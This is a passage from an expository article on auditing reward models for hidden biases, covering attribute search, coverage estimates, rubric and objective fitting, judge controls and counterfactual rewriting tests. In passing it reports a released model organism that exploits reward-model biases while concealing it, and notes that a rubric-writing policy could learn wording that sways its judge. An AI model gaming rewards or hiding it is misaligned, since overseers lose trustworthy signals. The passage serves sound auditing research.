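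| 3 | triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

Wang and colleagues traced the whole line of candidates back to one sampled answer that happened to contain a typo. The reward model penalized typos, but it penalized repeated words more. A search that kept only changes that raised the reward would have stopped at the typo. So would a search that, like RULEGEN, drops any refinement that doesn't improve on its parent.

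The selection rules explain how the lineage could survive. Before finding the frontier, the search removes at most the 40% of attributes with the lowest change in reward, so an attribute with a negative score can stay if enough others are worse. Repeated words scored 0% with the judge, which is the best possible result, so that attribute would be on the frontier unless another also scored 0% and had a higher change in reward. The next mutation produced a different kind of typographical fault, which raised the reward.

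The last step is less clearly an improvement. Triple spaces gained less reward than extra spacing in general, but the judge rated them lower. Each generation also used a different batch of prompts, so part of the difference may be noise.

Wang and colleagues found triple spaces in 0.0% of their sampled answers, so even a careful comparison of those answers could hardly have revealed the bias. The rate was also 0.0% for four of the other 16 attributes that reached the final test, including ending with the exact words "Hope this helps!" The search can therefore find attributes that rarely or never appear in its samples, though for triple spaces it needed a typo to start from.

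### Deep and wide searches

With a fixed budget, an auditor can test many first ideas once or keep revising a few. Wang and colleagues compared three ways to use 320 proposals. All three began with 64 attributes.

| Search | What follows the first 64 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Deep | four rounds, each with 4 variations of 16 survivors | 320 |
| Medium | two rounds, each with 8 variations of 16 survivors | 320 |
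| Flat | 4 variations of every attribute, before any testing | 320 |

Even the flat search contains variations, then. What it lacks is any feedback from tests about which attributes to vary.

The deep search did best, the medium one second and the flat one worst, both in a plot of the surviving attributes and on a combined measure that discounts near-duplicates. But cost limited Wang and colleagues to one run of each configuration, and only six of the 20 topics produced any attributes that passed validation. If the three searches were equally good, this exact order would still come up by chance one time in six. The results were roughly consistent across topics, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but Wang and colleagues write that firm conclusions would need more independent runs.

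The deep search also had a slightly larger budget because it retests its survivors more often. Under the published settings, it runs about 10% more tests than the flat search before duplicates are removed, which seems too small a difference to explain much. The triple-space case shows how depth could help, since the attribute was three mutations away from the first proposal. But the search that found it used the deep settings, and nobody knows whether a flat search with more starting ideas would have found it too.

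### Planting a bias to see whether the search finds it

An auditor can test a proposer by planting a known bias for it to find. Wang and colleagues chose three attributes that a program can detect: opening with an affirmative word such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and lists. They made two versions of an ordinary reward model's scores. The first added a bonus of b to each answer with the chosen attribute, and the second, which stood in for the judge, subtracted b from those answers. They added random noise to both versions to imitate the effect of everything else in an answer, then checked whether the proposer named the attribute.

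For the affirmative openings, they kept b fixed and increased the noise. The proposer still named the attribute when the signal was very weak compared with the noise. Wang and colleagues conclude that the proposer doesn't strictly pick attributes that separate high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones. It may simply mention whatever is conspicuous. (Ravuru and Srivastava's pipeline hides the labels from its proposer altogether and still gets useful candidates.) Proposing irrelevant attributes does little harm in an audit, because the tests that follow can remove those with no effect. But the proposer's success with "Certainly" is weak evidence of how it would do with something less conspicuous.

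Recall, meaning how often the proposer named the right attribute, depended heavily on how many of the sampled answers had that attribute. It was highest when a good share of the answers had it and a good share didn't, and it fell when nearly all or nearly none had it. This makes sense because the proposer works by comparing answers. If 1% of answers have some attribute and the proposer reads eight answers at a time, about 92% of those groups will contain no examples of it.

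Each point in these results comes from only ten trials, so the rates are rough. Eight successes out of ten, for example, would be compatible with a true rate between 49% and 94%. The experiment also tests only the proposal step. In a full search, clustering or selection could still eliminate the right attribute.

Wang and colleagues conclude that their search probably hasn't missed any "obvious and pervasive" biases but probably has missed others, since it found biases in only seven of 20 topics. The evidence for the first conclusion is reasonable, because all three planted attributes are obvious and common. Attributes absent from the samples are harder to find. The proposer might think of one unprompted, but otherwise the search can reach it only through mutation or if someone deliberately varies the samples.

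Varying the answers needn't take much extra work. Wang and colleagues already use six models of different sizes and a sampling temperature that encourages diversity. An auditor could also instruct some of the models to write badly, be rude, use unusual layouts or answer in the style of a legal contract. Even a few such answers give the mutation step more places to start, much as the one typo did.

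### Why more proposals may not help

The obvious response to poor coverage is to ask the language model for more proposals. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HypoSpace*, using problems for which they could list every valid answer. In one, the model is told which parts of a network respond when each part is disturbed, and has to propose wiring diagrams that fit, of which there are usually many. The researchers measured what share of the proposals were valid, what share were new, and what share of all the valid answers the model eventually found.

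The language models often kept proposing valid answers as the problems grew, but they repeated themselves more and found a smaller share of the possibilities. The same thing happened with real genetic data that more than 100 hypotheses could explain. These were models from 2025 and earlier, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and current ones may do better. The arithmetic behind the problem applies to any generator, though. If there are M valid explanations and the generator produces explanation h with probability p(h), the expected share it finds in N independent draws is

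(1/M) × the sum over all h of [1 − (1 − p(h))^N]

An explanation that the generator has a 0.001 probability of producing on each draw has about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 draws, and one with a probability of zero will never appear. If the generator's 20 most likely explanations make up 99% of its draws, 500 draws will find at most 25 different explanations on average, and 1,000 draws at most 30, even if thousands exist.

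Chen and colleagues conclude that the remedy is to change what the generator is likely to produce, and stratified sampling partly helped in their tests. The search by Wang and colleagues changes the likely output in two ways. It shows the proposer different answers each time, and in the mutation step it gives the language model the attribute's history and the rest of the current population, so the model can avoid what it has already tried.

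### Estimating what the search missed

CONGEN's list of candidates was complete, so there was no need to estimate its coverage. When a language model generates the candidates, coverage has to be measured, and there are at least three ways to do so.

An auditor can plant more attributes to estimate the search's recall. If the full search recovers 15 of 20 planted attributes, its recall on attributes of that kind is about 75%. It is hard to plant attributes that resemble the unknown ones, which are probably stranger than lists and headers. An auditor could take ideas from the 52 reward-model biases that Marks and colleagues (2025) compiled for an exercise in auditing a language model. *Diff Mining* (2026) reprints the list, which includes a preference for color words in Spanish answers, a preference for putting every sentence of a Korean answer on its own line, and a penalty for numerals in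 Arabic answers. A search that used only English prompts would miss all three, and planting them would reveal that gap. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released an open version of the language model from that exercise, which exploits reward-model biases while concealing that it does so. Newly invented attributes make a safer test, because all this material is public and the proposer may have seen it in training.

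The auditor also has to decide what counts as finding a planted attribute, such as whether "vivid description" is a success when the planted attribute is color words. *Searching for What Matters* (2026), which introduces a benchmark that hides known mechanisms in tables of data, describes the same difficulty. A proposal can be valid without matching the planted answer, or it can involve the right variables but get the direction or the conditions wrong. The auditor can compare the two descriptions by applying them to the same few hundred answers and measuring how often they pick out the same ones.

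**Repeat the search.** If most findings turn up in only one run, there are probably many more to find. An estimator from ecology called Chao1 puts a number on this:

estimated total = D + f1² / (2 × f2)

D is the number of different items seen so far, and f1 and f2 are the numbers seen exactly once and exactly twice. In an example from *Apodex Discovery* (2026), an AI agent had to estimate how many different documents a source held. With 391 documents seen, 336 of them once and 51 twice, the formula gives about 1,498. The agent had earlier estimated 100. For an audit, suppose ten runs confirm 40 different biases, 20 of them in only one run and 10 in exactly two. The estimate is 40 + 400/20 = 60, so about 20 are still missing.

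Estimates from a handful of runs are rough, because rare items can together make up a large part of the total and still rarely appear in the sample. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) studies this using 15 answers by a language model to one question, and represents the unseen answers as 21 further meanings with a probability of 1% each. Together those 21 would make up about a fifth of the model's answers, but another 15 answers would on average reveal only three of them. Repeated runs also can't detect a bias that the generator would never propose, so Chao1 is better read as a lower limit.

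**Use different proposers.** The overlap between two independent searches also contains information about what both missed. If one search finds n1 biases, another finds n2, and m appear in both, the Chapman formula estimates the total as

(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

The two searches have found 20 and 15 biases, with 9 in common, which makes 26 different biases. The formula estimates a total of about 33. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals, and software engineers have used it to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected a program. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies it to incomplete records of AI agents' actions and cites an earlier use on security audits by language models.

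The formula assumes that the searches are independent. Two language models trained on much the same text will tend to propose the same conspicuous attributes and overlook the same obscure ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate can also be too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to count the citations in a body of work by searching for them once by label and once by name. A citation needed only one of the two, so the searches overlapped little and the estimated total was too high. Two audits could also overlap too little if one used only prompts about coding and the other only prompts about politics.

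It therefore helps to choose proposers that work in different ways, not just two language models with the same instructions. *RewardExplainer* proposes mechanisms for individual pairs of responses, tests them, and combines the ones that survive. For 50 pairs, this left six mechanisms, including a possible preference for uncertainty expressed in numbers. Sparse autoencoders don't depend on a language model to think of the attribute, although Wang and colleagues write that their first attempts to find undesirable rewarded features this way were less fruitful. Users of the trained model are another source, and their complaints drew OpenAI's attention to the goblins. If a complaint leads to a rewarded attribute that no run of the search proposed, the auditor knows without a formula that the search is incomplete.

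## Scoring how well a candidate reproduces the preferences

Many candidates sound right, so the auditor scores each one by comparing its predictions with the actual scores or labels. For example, "Longer answers win" predicts a winner for every pair whose responses differ in length. If its predictions match the recorded winner in 58 out of 100 pairs, its reproduction score on the simplest measure is 58%. Other measures can rank the same candidates differently, and a high score may be due more to the judge than to the candidate.

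### Credit without penalties

One of the DENDRAL programs, MSRANK, ranked candidate structures by how well each accounted for a mass spectrum. Lindsay and colleagues give its score as a sum over the ions (charged fragments) that a structure can explain:

Score = sum over explained ions of (importance × plausibility)

Importance is usually the ion's mass times its intensity, so heavy, abundant fragments count most. Plausibility reflects how believable the proposed way of producing the ion is.

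In the earlier example of ethanol and methyl ether, the rule that every bond breaks predicts pieces of mass 15, 17, 29 and 31 for ethanol, and only 15 and 31 for methyl ether. Suppose a spectrum has peaks at 15, 29 and 31 with intensities of 10, 30 and 100, and every plausibility is 1. Ethanol explains all three peaks and scores 150 + 870 + 3,100 = 4,120. Methyl ether explains two and scores 150 + 3,100 = 3,250, so ethanol ranks first.

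If the peak at 29 is removed, the remaining peaks are exactly those the rule predicts for methyl ether. For ethanol, the rule predicts two fragments that don't appear. Yet both structures score 3,250, because MSRANK gives credit for explained ions and subtracts nothing for predicted ions that never appear. A theory that lets any atoms end up in any fragment would therefore explain every peak in every spectrum and always score high. Ignoring missing peaks is partly justified, because a fragment can break up again before the instrument records it, so a missing peak is weak evidence. RULEMOD's score, by contrast, did subtract points for false predictions.

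"The reward model likes answers that suit the user" has the same fault, because someone who already knows which response won can make it fit. The fix is to use each candidate to predict the winner before checking the label, and to count the wrong predictions. In Inverse Constitutional AI, Findeis et al. have a language model read each pair and record which response a principle favors, or that the principle isn't relevant. They then rank principles by correct predictions minus incorrect ones. A principle with 30 right and 25 wrong scores 5, so it ranks below one with 10 right and 1 wrong, which scores 9.

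### Agreement and KL divergence

A reward model gives more than a winner. Through the Bradley–Terry formula, its scores become a probability that one response beats the other, and a judge can give a probability too. The auditor can then measure agreement, the share of pairs in which both favor the same response, or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities themselves. If the reward model gives the first response a probability p of winning and the judge gives it q,

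KL = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. Two invented pairs show how the measures differ.

| | Reward model (p) | Judge (q) | Same winner? | KL | KL for a judge that always gives 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Yes | 0.226 | 0.368 |
| Pair 2 | 0.55 | 0.40 | No | 0.046 | 0.005 |

Agreement gives full credit for pair 1 and none for pair 2, while KL is about five times higher for pair 1 than for pair 2. Both measures are defensible. In pair 2, the reward model scores the two responses almost equally, so picking the wrong winner matters little. In pair 1, the judge picks the right winner, but its probability of 0.60 corresponds to a score gap of 0.4, while the reward model's 0.90 corresponds to a gap of 2.2.

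The last column shows why a KL value shouldn't be read on its own. The judge's KL is lower on pair 2 (0.046) than on pair 1, but the judge does better than a constant answer of 0.50 on pair 1 and worse on pair 2. An average KL should therefore be reported with the average KL from always answering 0.50 on the same pairs.

KL also penalizes overconfidence heavily. If the reward model gives 0.50 on a pair, a judge that gives 0.99 has a KL of 1.61, and a judge that gives exactly 1 has an infinite KL. A few such pairs can dominate the average, so it is worth reporting agreement as well.

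### ARGO: searching for the rubric with the best score

Sodhi and colleagues call their rubric-writing method ARGO, short for Automated Rubric Grader Optimization. It looks for the rubric that minimizes the average KL between the reward model's probabilities and those of a judge using that rubric. A language model, the policy, writes the rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves it by repeating four steps:

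1. *Generate.* The policy writes a batch of rubrics, each with grading criteria, descriptions of them and a scoring scheme.
2. *Score.* A judge, which is a reasoning model that doesn't change during the search, applies each rubric to the training pairs. The rubric's score is the average match with the reward model.
3. *Update.* Reinforcement learning makes the policy more likely to write rubrics like the high-scoring ones.
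4. *Feed back.* The policy's prompt changes to include what worked and what didn't in the last round.

The policy is under the same kind of pressure as a chat model in training. It could learn wording that shifts this particular judge's verdicts in the right direction, regardless of what the words mean to a human reader.

Sodhi and colleagues ran ARGO on reward models for two populations of raters. Population A resembles ordinary ChatGPT users, and population B consists of experts who know OpenAI's policies better. A top rubric for population A ranks accuracy fourth and notes a possible penalty for refusing to guess when the user invites speculation. The one for population B starts with giving exactly what the user requested, with few extras, and ranks accuracy second. It penalizes claims to have done something the model can't have done, such as "email sent", and favors refusals of under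 60 words. The two populations saw different prompts and responses, so the rubrics reflect differences in material as well as in taste. Running both reward models on one shared set of pairs would help separate these effects.

They tried a third reward model, trained on people's comparisons of web pages with the same content but different designs. The rubrics ranked content, layout and typography above whether the page worked. In one example, the reward model preferred the better-looking page even though its buttons were broken.

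The rubrics for population B got simpler over 1,000 steps of training, and their accuracy jumped twice. In the first 200 steps they had many overrides, such as a cap of 3 on the overall score for any response with an invented citation. From step 200 to 599 they used weights, for example 30% for fulfilling the task, 20% for accuracy and 5% for tone. After that, most of the overrides and weights disappeared, and the judge largely decided how to combine the criteria. Sodhi and colleagues think the early rules were brittle and easy to misapply, and that simpler rubrics generalize better. That may well be right, but someone reading the final rubric can see the criteria but not how the judge will resolve conflicts between them.

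Rubrics trained on population A's reward model reached 76% accuracy, while those trained on the raters' own labels reached 64%. The gap is hard to interpret because Sodhi and colleagues don't state which labels they used to measure the 64%. If they used the reward model's labels, the rubrics trained on the raters' labels were worse. If they used the raters' labels, part of the gap comes from noise in those labels, which would lower the score of even a perfect rubric.

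ARGO learns one rubric per domain, which Sodhi and colleagues consider too coarse for a domain that mixes, say, sales reports with legal documents. They also don't know how reliably a developer could delete an unwanted criterion from a rubric, train a model against the edited rubric, and remove the behavior without causing new problems.

### Obj-Disco: fitting a weighted sum

An alternative is to score each criterion separately and fit the weights to the data. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, do this with a system called Obj-Disco. It approximates the reward with a small number of objectives, each a phrase such as "increase response length and verbosity". For each objective, a judge gives every response a score s between 0 and 1. In the simplest version,

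predicted reward = w1 × s1 + w2 × s2 + … + wk × sk

The user chooses k, the maximum number of objectives. Besides the reward, Obj-Disco needs checkpoints, which are copies of the language model saved at intervals while it trained on that reward. They show which behaviors grew during training. Obj-Disco is designed to minimize the root-mean-square difference between actual and predicted reward, over responses from all the checkpoints.

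Nobody can try every set of k phrases, so the search is greedy and adds one objective at a time:

1. It draws a random pool of prompts and keeps those with the largest remaining error.
2. A language model reads how the responses to these prompts changed from checkpoint to checkpoint, along with the objectives already found, and proposes new ones.
3. The search picks the proposal that reduces the error most.
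4. It tests the winner in two ways. Several judge models must arrive at similar scores from the description alone, and the average score must follow a smooth curve across the checkpoints. If either test fails, the search discards the objective and goes on to the next round.

Suppose an answer has a reward of 0.80 and the objectives found so far predict 0.55. A new objective is scored only on how much of the remaining 0.25 it explains, so a rewording of an old one scores close to zero. For the same reason, RULEMOD set aside peaks it had already explained. But when two attributes usually occur together, the first one chosen can be credited with an effect that is due to the other.

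The fourth step also strictly limits what the search can find. The permitted curves describe steady growth or growth that levels off, so an objective that rose and then fell could fail this step. An attribute that the language model never learned to produce shows no trend. Obj-Disco would probably miss the bias toward triple spaces unless some model in training had started to use them.

To test a finished set of objectives, Chen and colleagues train a fresh language model on them and score its responses with the original reward:

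Model-Fit = average reward of the model trained on the discovered objectives / average reward of the model trained on the original reward

They did this in eight settings with six trials each. In four, the true reward was a weighted sum of three known objectives for summarizing Reddit posts. The other four used trained reward models, including a smaller relative of Skywork-V2-8B. Only Obj-Disco consistently exceeded 90%. A simpler method, which names all k objectives at once from a random sample, sometimes came close but varied more.

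Model-Fit is a ratio of average scores, so it depends on where zero is, and Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. If the two models average 4.5 and 5.0, the ratio is 90%. Adding 10 to every score raises it to 97% without changing any preference, so a Model-Fit of 90% doesn't mean that the objectives reproduce 90% of the reward model's preferences. The ratio also doesn't account for the language model's score before training. If that score was already 4.0, the discovered objectives recovered only half of the gain.

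A study with human participants avoids this problem. Participants saw a response from the model trained on the original reward and chose the most similar of four others. They chose the Obj-Disco model's response 35.6% of the time and the simpler method's 27.1%. The model before training got 20.6%, and a method that generates objectives and filters them in rounds got 16.7%. An even split would be 25%, so Obj-Disco has a modest advantage. In another study, participants saw example responses and picked which of four objectives the examples illustrated. They were right 39.9% of the time with examples that Obj-Disco had selected and 25.5% with random ones. Most answers were wrong even with the selected examples, which suggests that people may not understand the descriptions the way the judges do.

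Chen and colleagues also examined a small open reward model that is supposed to reward helpfulness. In one run, Obj-Disco gave a weight of 0.35 to specific and clear practical advice, 0.27 to length, and 0.08 to "permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". A judge flagged at least one misaligned objective in 20 of Obj-Disco's 34 runs (58.8%), compared with 15 runs (44.1%) for a list of 15 objectives written in advance, 20.6% of runs for the filtering method, and none for naming everything at once. The difference between Obj-Disco and the list is small enough to be chance, but such a list works only if somebody has already thought of the problem. An auditor should also run the search several times, because at this rate a single run misses the problem 41% of the time, while three independent runs would all miss it about 7% of the time.

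### When there are only labels

A preference dataset records winners but no scores, so the auditor can only measure how well a candidate predicts the labels. Findeis et al. look for a list of at most n principles (a "constitution") that lets a language model reproduce as many labels as possible. A language model sees one labeled pair at a time and proposes principles that would explain the choice. The method clusters the proposals and keeps one from each cluster, and the language model then uses each remaining principle to vote on every training pair. The method drops principles whose votes are wrong more often than right or that apply to less than 10% of the data, and keeps the best n. A judge then reads the whole list and picks winners in held-out pairs.

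Findeis et al. tested this on 648 AlpacaEval pairs, each labeled by four people, using 65 pairs for the search and another 65 for the test. GPT-4o matched the labels about as well with a constitution as with an ordinary prompt to choose the better response. The constitution may have described the labels correctly, but this result isn't evidence that it did, since the judge did about as well without it.

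They then reversed every label. The judge now matched 27% of the labels with the ordinary prompt and 66% with the constitution. In a larger test, with 324 pairs for each half, the figures were 34% and 61%. The judge's own preferences can't explain this improvement, so the principles must have carried information about the labels. They didn't carry all of it, because reversing each verdict from the ordinary prompt would have matched about 73% of the labels in the smaller test and 66% in the larger. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same constitutions in the smaller test, did no better than chance.

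Movva and colleagues convert each response into a list of numbers with a text encoder, subtract one list from the other in each pair, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder learns 32 features for each dataset, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A logistic regression, which fits one weight per feature, then predicts the label, so they don't need a judge to pick the winner.

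They measure success by AUC, which is the probability that the regression gives the first response a higher chance of winning in a randomly chosen pair where the first response won than in one where the second won. Guessing gets 0.5. To estimate the best achievable result, they fine-tuned a reward model on each dataset. The last column below shows the features' improvement over guessing as a fraction of the reward model's improvement.

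| Dataset | Features | Reward model | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.766 | 67% |

The features score higher on Reddit than on LMArena but explain a smaller share of what can be explained. On HH-RLHF they leave most of it unexplained, perhaps partly because they don't take the prompt into account. When Movva and colleagues let the full encoder representation of the response interact with the prompt, AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

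These scores are for the features' numerical values. A language model writes the English descriptions afterwards, based on pairs where a feature is strongly active. To check a description, Movva and colleagues have another language model apply it to 300 new pairs, then compute the correlation between its answers and the feature's values. The average correlation was 0.33, and about 20 of the 32 features per dataset passed a significance test. Predicting labels from the descriptions alone would probably score below 0.672.

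Other evidence suggests that the descriptions are meaningful. Some annotators in Community Alignment explained why they chose a response. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. Movva and colleagues also compared the ten strongest features from their method with the ten best principles from Inverse Constitutional AI on each of five datasets. After accounting for length, 43 of the 50 features and 28 of the 50 principles significantly predicted the labels.

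### How noise limits the score

People disagree with each other, and sometimes with themselves, so no explanation can predict every label. If 75% of people would choose response A in some pair, the best prediction is A, and it will be wrong for a quarter of annotators. Over a whole dataset, the highest expected accuracy is the average, across pairs, of the percentage of people who would choose the more popular response.

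Suppose labels depart from the majority view at random with probability e, and a candidate matches the majority view in a share a of pairs. Its expected accuracy on the labels is

a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

With e = 0.25, a perfect candidate scores 75%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 65%. Scoring 65% is much more impressive on a dataset where the ceiling is 75% than on one where it is 95%.

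Finding the ceiling on accuracy takes more than one label per pair, and the rate at which two annotators agree doesn't determine it. If people split 75 to 25 on every pair, two random annotators agree 62.5% of the time and the ceiling is 75%. If people are unanimous on a quarter of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, two random annotators also agree 62.5% of the time, but the ceiling is 62.5%. Several labels per pair, as in AlpacaEval, can help distinguish these cases.

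Movva and colleagues compare candidates against a fine-tuned reward model, which needs only one label per pair. Its accuracy shows how well another model can predict the labels, which may be below the highest accuracy possible. On Community Alignment, their largest dataset, a reward model with 3 billion parameters correctly predicted 68.6% of held-out labels, and one with 8 billion predicted 68.7%. We would expect such a small gain if noise were the main limit, but both models could also be missing the same thing.

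Label noise is mostly not a problem when the target is a reward model, because a reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time. Noise therefore doesn't explain why ARGO's rubrics disagree with the reward model on about a quarter of pairs, but it could explain a lower score against human labels. Suppose a rubric matches the reward model on 76% of pairs, the reward model matches human labels on 70%, and the two kinds of mismatch are unrelated. The rubric then matches the human labels on 0.76 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.30, or about 60%.

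### How much of the score belongs to the judge

A vague rubric can score well because the judge falls back on its own preferences. If the rubric is "prefer the better answer", the judge will choose what it would have chosen anyway, and agreement will be high when the reward model has similar preferences. The basic control is to run the same judge on the same pairs with no rubric. If it scores 70% without the rubric and 72% with it, the rubric has added two percentage points.

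Findeis et al. report this control, so we can tell that their result on the original AlpacaEval labels means little and their result on the reversed labels means more. Sodhi et al. don't report it for ARGO. Their judge stayed the same while accuracy rose during training, so the wording of the rubrics clearly made a difference. But the early rubrics, with their brittle overrides, may have made the judge worse than it would have been with no rubric, and some of the later gain could be recovery from that. We don't know how much of the 76% is due to the rubric. It would also be informative to score population B's rubric against population A's reward model. If it did nearly as well as A's own rubric, most of the score would come from criteria that any sensible judge applies.

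Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured the judge's contribution differently. They kept the principles the same and changed how the winner was chosen. In one version, a language model read the constitution and picked the winner. In another, each principle voted separately and the majority won. Over three datasets and six models, the language model matched 64.5% of held-out labels and the majority vote matched 60.7%. The two methods picked the same winner only 73.4% of the time, so more than a quarter of the decisions depended on how the principles were applied.

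They then discarded weak principles early and rewrote mediocre ones using examples where those principles had succeeded and failed. "Uses more specific and professional language" is typical of the original principles. One of the new ones favors concrete feature specifics "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". The language model now scored 65.5% and the majority vote 64.6%, and the two agreed 78.4% of the time. Clifford and colleagues infer that the language model had been filling gaps in the original principles. A majority vote counts trivial and important principles equally, but anyone can check how it produced its answer.

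Models can interpret even a single principle differently. When two models both considered one of the original principles relevant to a pair, they agreed on which response it favored 72.2% of the time. Two runs of the same model agreed 80.5% of the time. An auditor should therefore report which judge produced the score and, if possible, repeat the scoring with a second judge. Fitting weights, as Obj-Disco does, means the judge no longer decides how to combine the criteria, but it still has to interpret them.

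### Length and unseen prompts

Because length predicts so many preferences, an auditor should also score a rule that uses only word counts, which takes almost no effort. If "the longer response wins" matches 62% of the labels and an elaborate rubric matches 64%, the rubric may be little more than an indirect description of length. Neither the ARGO results nor Clifford and colleagues' comparison includes such a rule, and the baselines that Findeis et al. list don't isolate length.

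Movva and colleagues come closest. When they estimate a feature's effect, they include the difference in word count, ℓ, in the regression:

P(first response preferred) = sigmoid(α + β × z + γ × ℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, α is a constant, and γ captures the effect of length. The estimate of β shows what the feature predicts among pairs with the same difference in length. If β is 0.4, an increase of one standard deviation in the feature multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.4, or about 1.5. Without the length term, features that merely track length would look like preferences. But the term can also remove too much. If people like complete answers, and complete answers are longer, some of the effect of completeness will be attributed to length. An auditor who can query a reward model can vary either completeness or length while holding the other fixed.

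The last control is to score candidates on prompts that were not used to generate or choose them. All the label-prediction results here use held-out data. Clifford and colleagues' majority vote matched 69.5% of the training labels but 60.7% of the test labels. They had picked the 30 principles that made the vote most accurate on the training pairs, and some of those principles had succeeded by luck. With AlpacaEval and the model DeepSeek v3.1, the median principle applied to about two of the 520 training pairs and was right every time. The principles' average accuracy was 88% on the training pairs and 59% on the test pairs.

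The auditor should split the data by prompt, so that all the responses to a prompt fall in the same half. In Community Alignment, for example, each prompt comes with four candidate responses, which can form up to six pairs. If some of those pairs are in the training half and others in the test half, a principle about one travel question can pass the test because the same question appears in both halves.

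## Testing a candidate by changing the responses

A candidate can predict preferences on unseen prompts and still be wrong about their cause. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a reward model favors positive sentiment. If the negative responses in the dataset also tend to have more typos, the positive responses may score higher on average even when sentiment has no effect on the score.

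Suppose a reward model subtracts 2 points for typos, and 80% of the negative responses have typos but 20% of the positive ones do. Positive responses will then average 1.2 points higher. The explanation "positive responses win" will also predict the model's preferences well on held-out prompts, as long as typos and negativity still occur together there. A developer might then try to correct a preference for positivity that the model doesn't have.

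### Counterfactual pairs

To separate the two attributes, the auditor can change one and leave the other alone. A counterfactual pair is two versions of a response that differ, as nearly as possible, only in one attribute. Wang and colleagues have a language model produce such pairs by rewriting sampled responses, and compute two averages for each attribute A:

R(A) = average of (score with A − score without A)

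J(A) = average of the judge's verdicts (1 if it prefers the version with A, 0.5 for a tie, 0 otherwise)

They call R(A) the bias strength. In this notation, they count an attribute as a bias when R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5. In the following invented example, the attribute is ending with a compliment on the user's question.

| Pair | Score with | Score without | Difference | Judge prefers | Verdict |
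|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.6 | +0.5 | without | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 | neither | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.2 | +1.8 | without | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.9 | +0.4 | with | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | +0.1 | without | 0 |
| Average | | | +0.5 | | 0.3 |

R(A) is 0.5 and J(A) is 0.3, so the compliment counts as a bias. But pair 3 contributes most of the effect, and without it R(A) would be about 0.18. A large R(A) can come from a big effect on a few responses or a small effect on nearly all of them, so it helps to report the share of pairs in which the score rose (here, four out of five). Five pairs are also far too few, since the 95% confidence interval for R(A) runs from about −0.5 to 1.5. Wang and colleagues used a sample of 240 for each topic when they tested triple spaces.

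### When the judge has the same bias

The condition on J(A) is meant to pick out attributes that people wouldn't want. Wang and colleagues use Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of people, and they expect the choice of judge to matter little as long as it is capable and aligned. The substitution seems safe for triple spaces, since the judge prefers the version with them only 2% of the time. Other cases are more debatable. When users ask for confirmation of a conspiracy theory, Skywork-V2-8B rewards answers that suggest seeing a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress. The judge prefers the answer without this suggestion about four times in five, but some people would prefer the answer with it.

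The two conditions only identify attributes on which two models disagree. Wang and colleagues point out that the method could compare any two models, even if neither is better than the other.

The search misses any bias that the judge shares with the reward model, because it looks for disagreement between the two. If both favor overconfident answers, with an R(A) of 1.5 and a J(A) of 0.7, the search treats overconfidence as a legitimate preference and discards it. This could easily happen with length or flattery, which language models often favor. *BiasScope* (2026) automates the search for unknown biases in judges, so an auditor could use it to check the judge first. A simpler precaution is to list every attribute with a large R(A), whatever the judge prefers, and ask people to compare some of the pairs.

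The judge's verdicts also depend on which model wrote the edit. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast as rewriters in their final test. For 11 of the 17 attributes, J(A) was highest on the edits by Claude Haiku, which comes from the same company as the judge. Haiku may write better edits, or the judge may favor a related model's style. For the attribute of describing the mistakes that get people caught when they do something unethical, J(A) was 0.57 with Haiku's edits but 0.23 and 0.21 with the others. An audit that used only Haiku would not have counted this attribute as a bias.

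### The same attribute on different prompts

To check their method, Wang and colleagues measured R(A) for seven formatting habits that earlier research had studied. They used 512 prompts from a broad mix of datasets and 64 prompts asking for how-to guides.

| Format | R(A), broad mix | R(A), how-to guides |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +0.39 | +1.04 |
| Lists | +0.02 | +2.30 |
| Affirmative opening ("Sure") | −0.48 | −0.86 |
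| Italics | −0.60 | −0.74 |
| Links | −0.84 | −0.10 |
| Exclamation marks | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| Emoji | −2.20 | −1.48 |

On the broad mix, Skywork-V2-8B favored only bold text. These results roughly match what the earlier research found in a different reward model, which is some evidence that the rewriting method works.

The effect of triple spaces depends on the prompt even more than the effect of lists does. Wang and colleagues measured it on all 20 of their topics and found that R(A) ranged from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails, and was positive for 13 topics. The average is only 0.07, so an auditor who pooled the topics would probably conclude that triple spaces don't matter, although they raise or lower the score substantially on most topics. The statement "Skywork-V2-8B rewards triple spaces" is therefore incomplete, and it is false for workplace emails. An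 auditor should report which set of prompts each R(A) was measured on.

### How rewriting goes wrong

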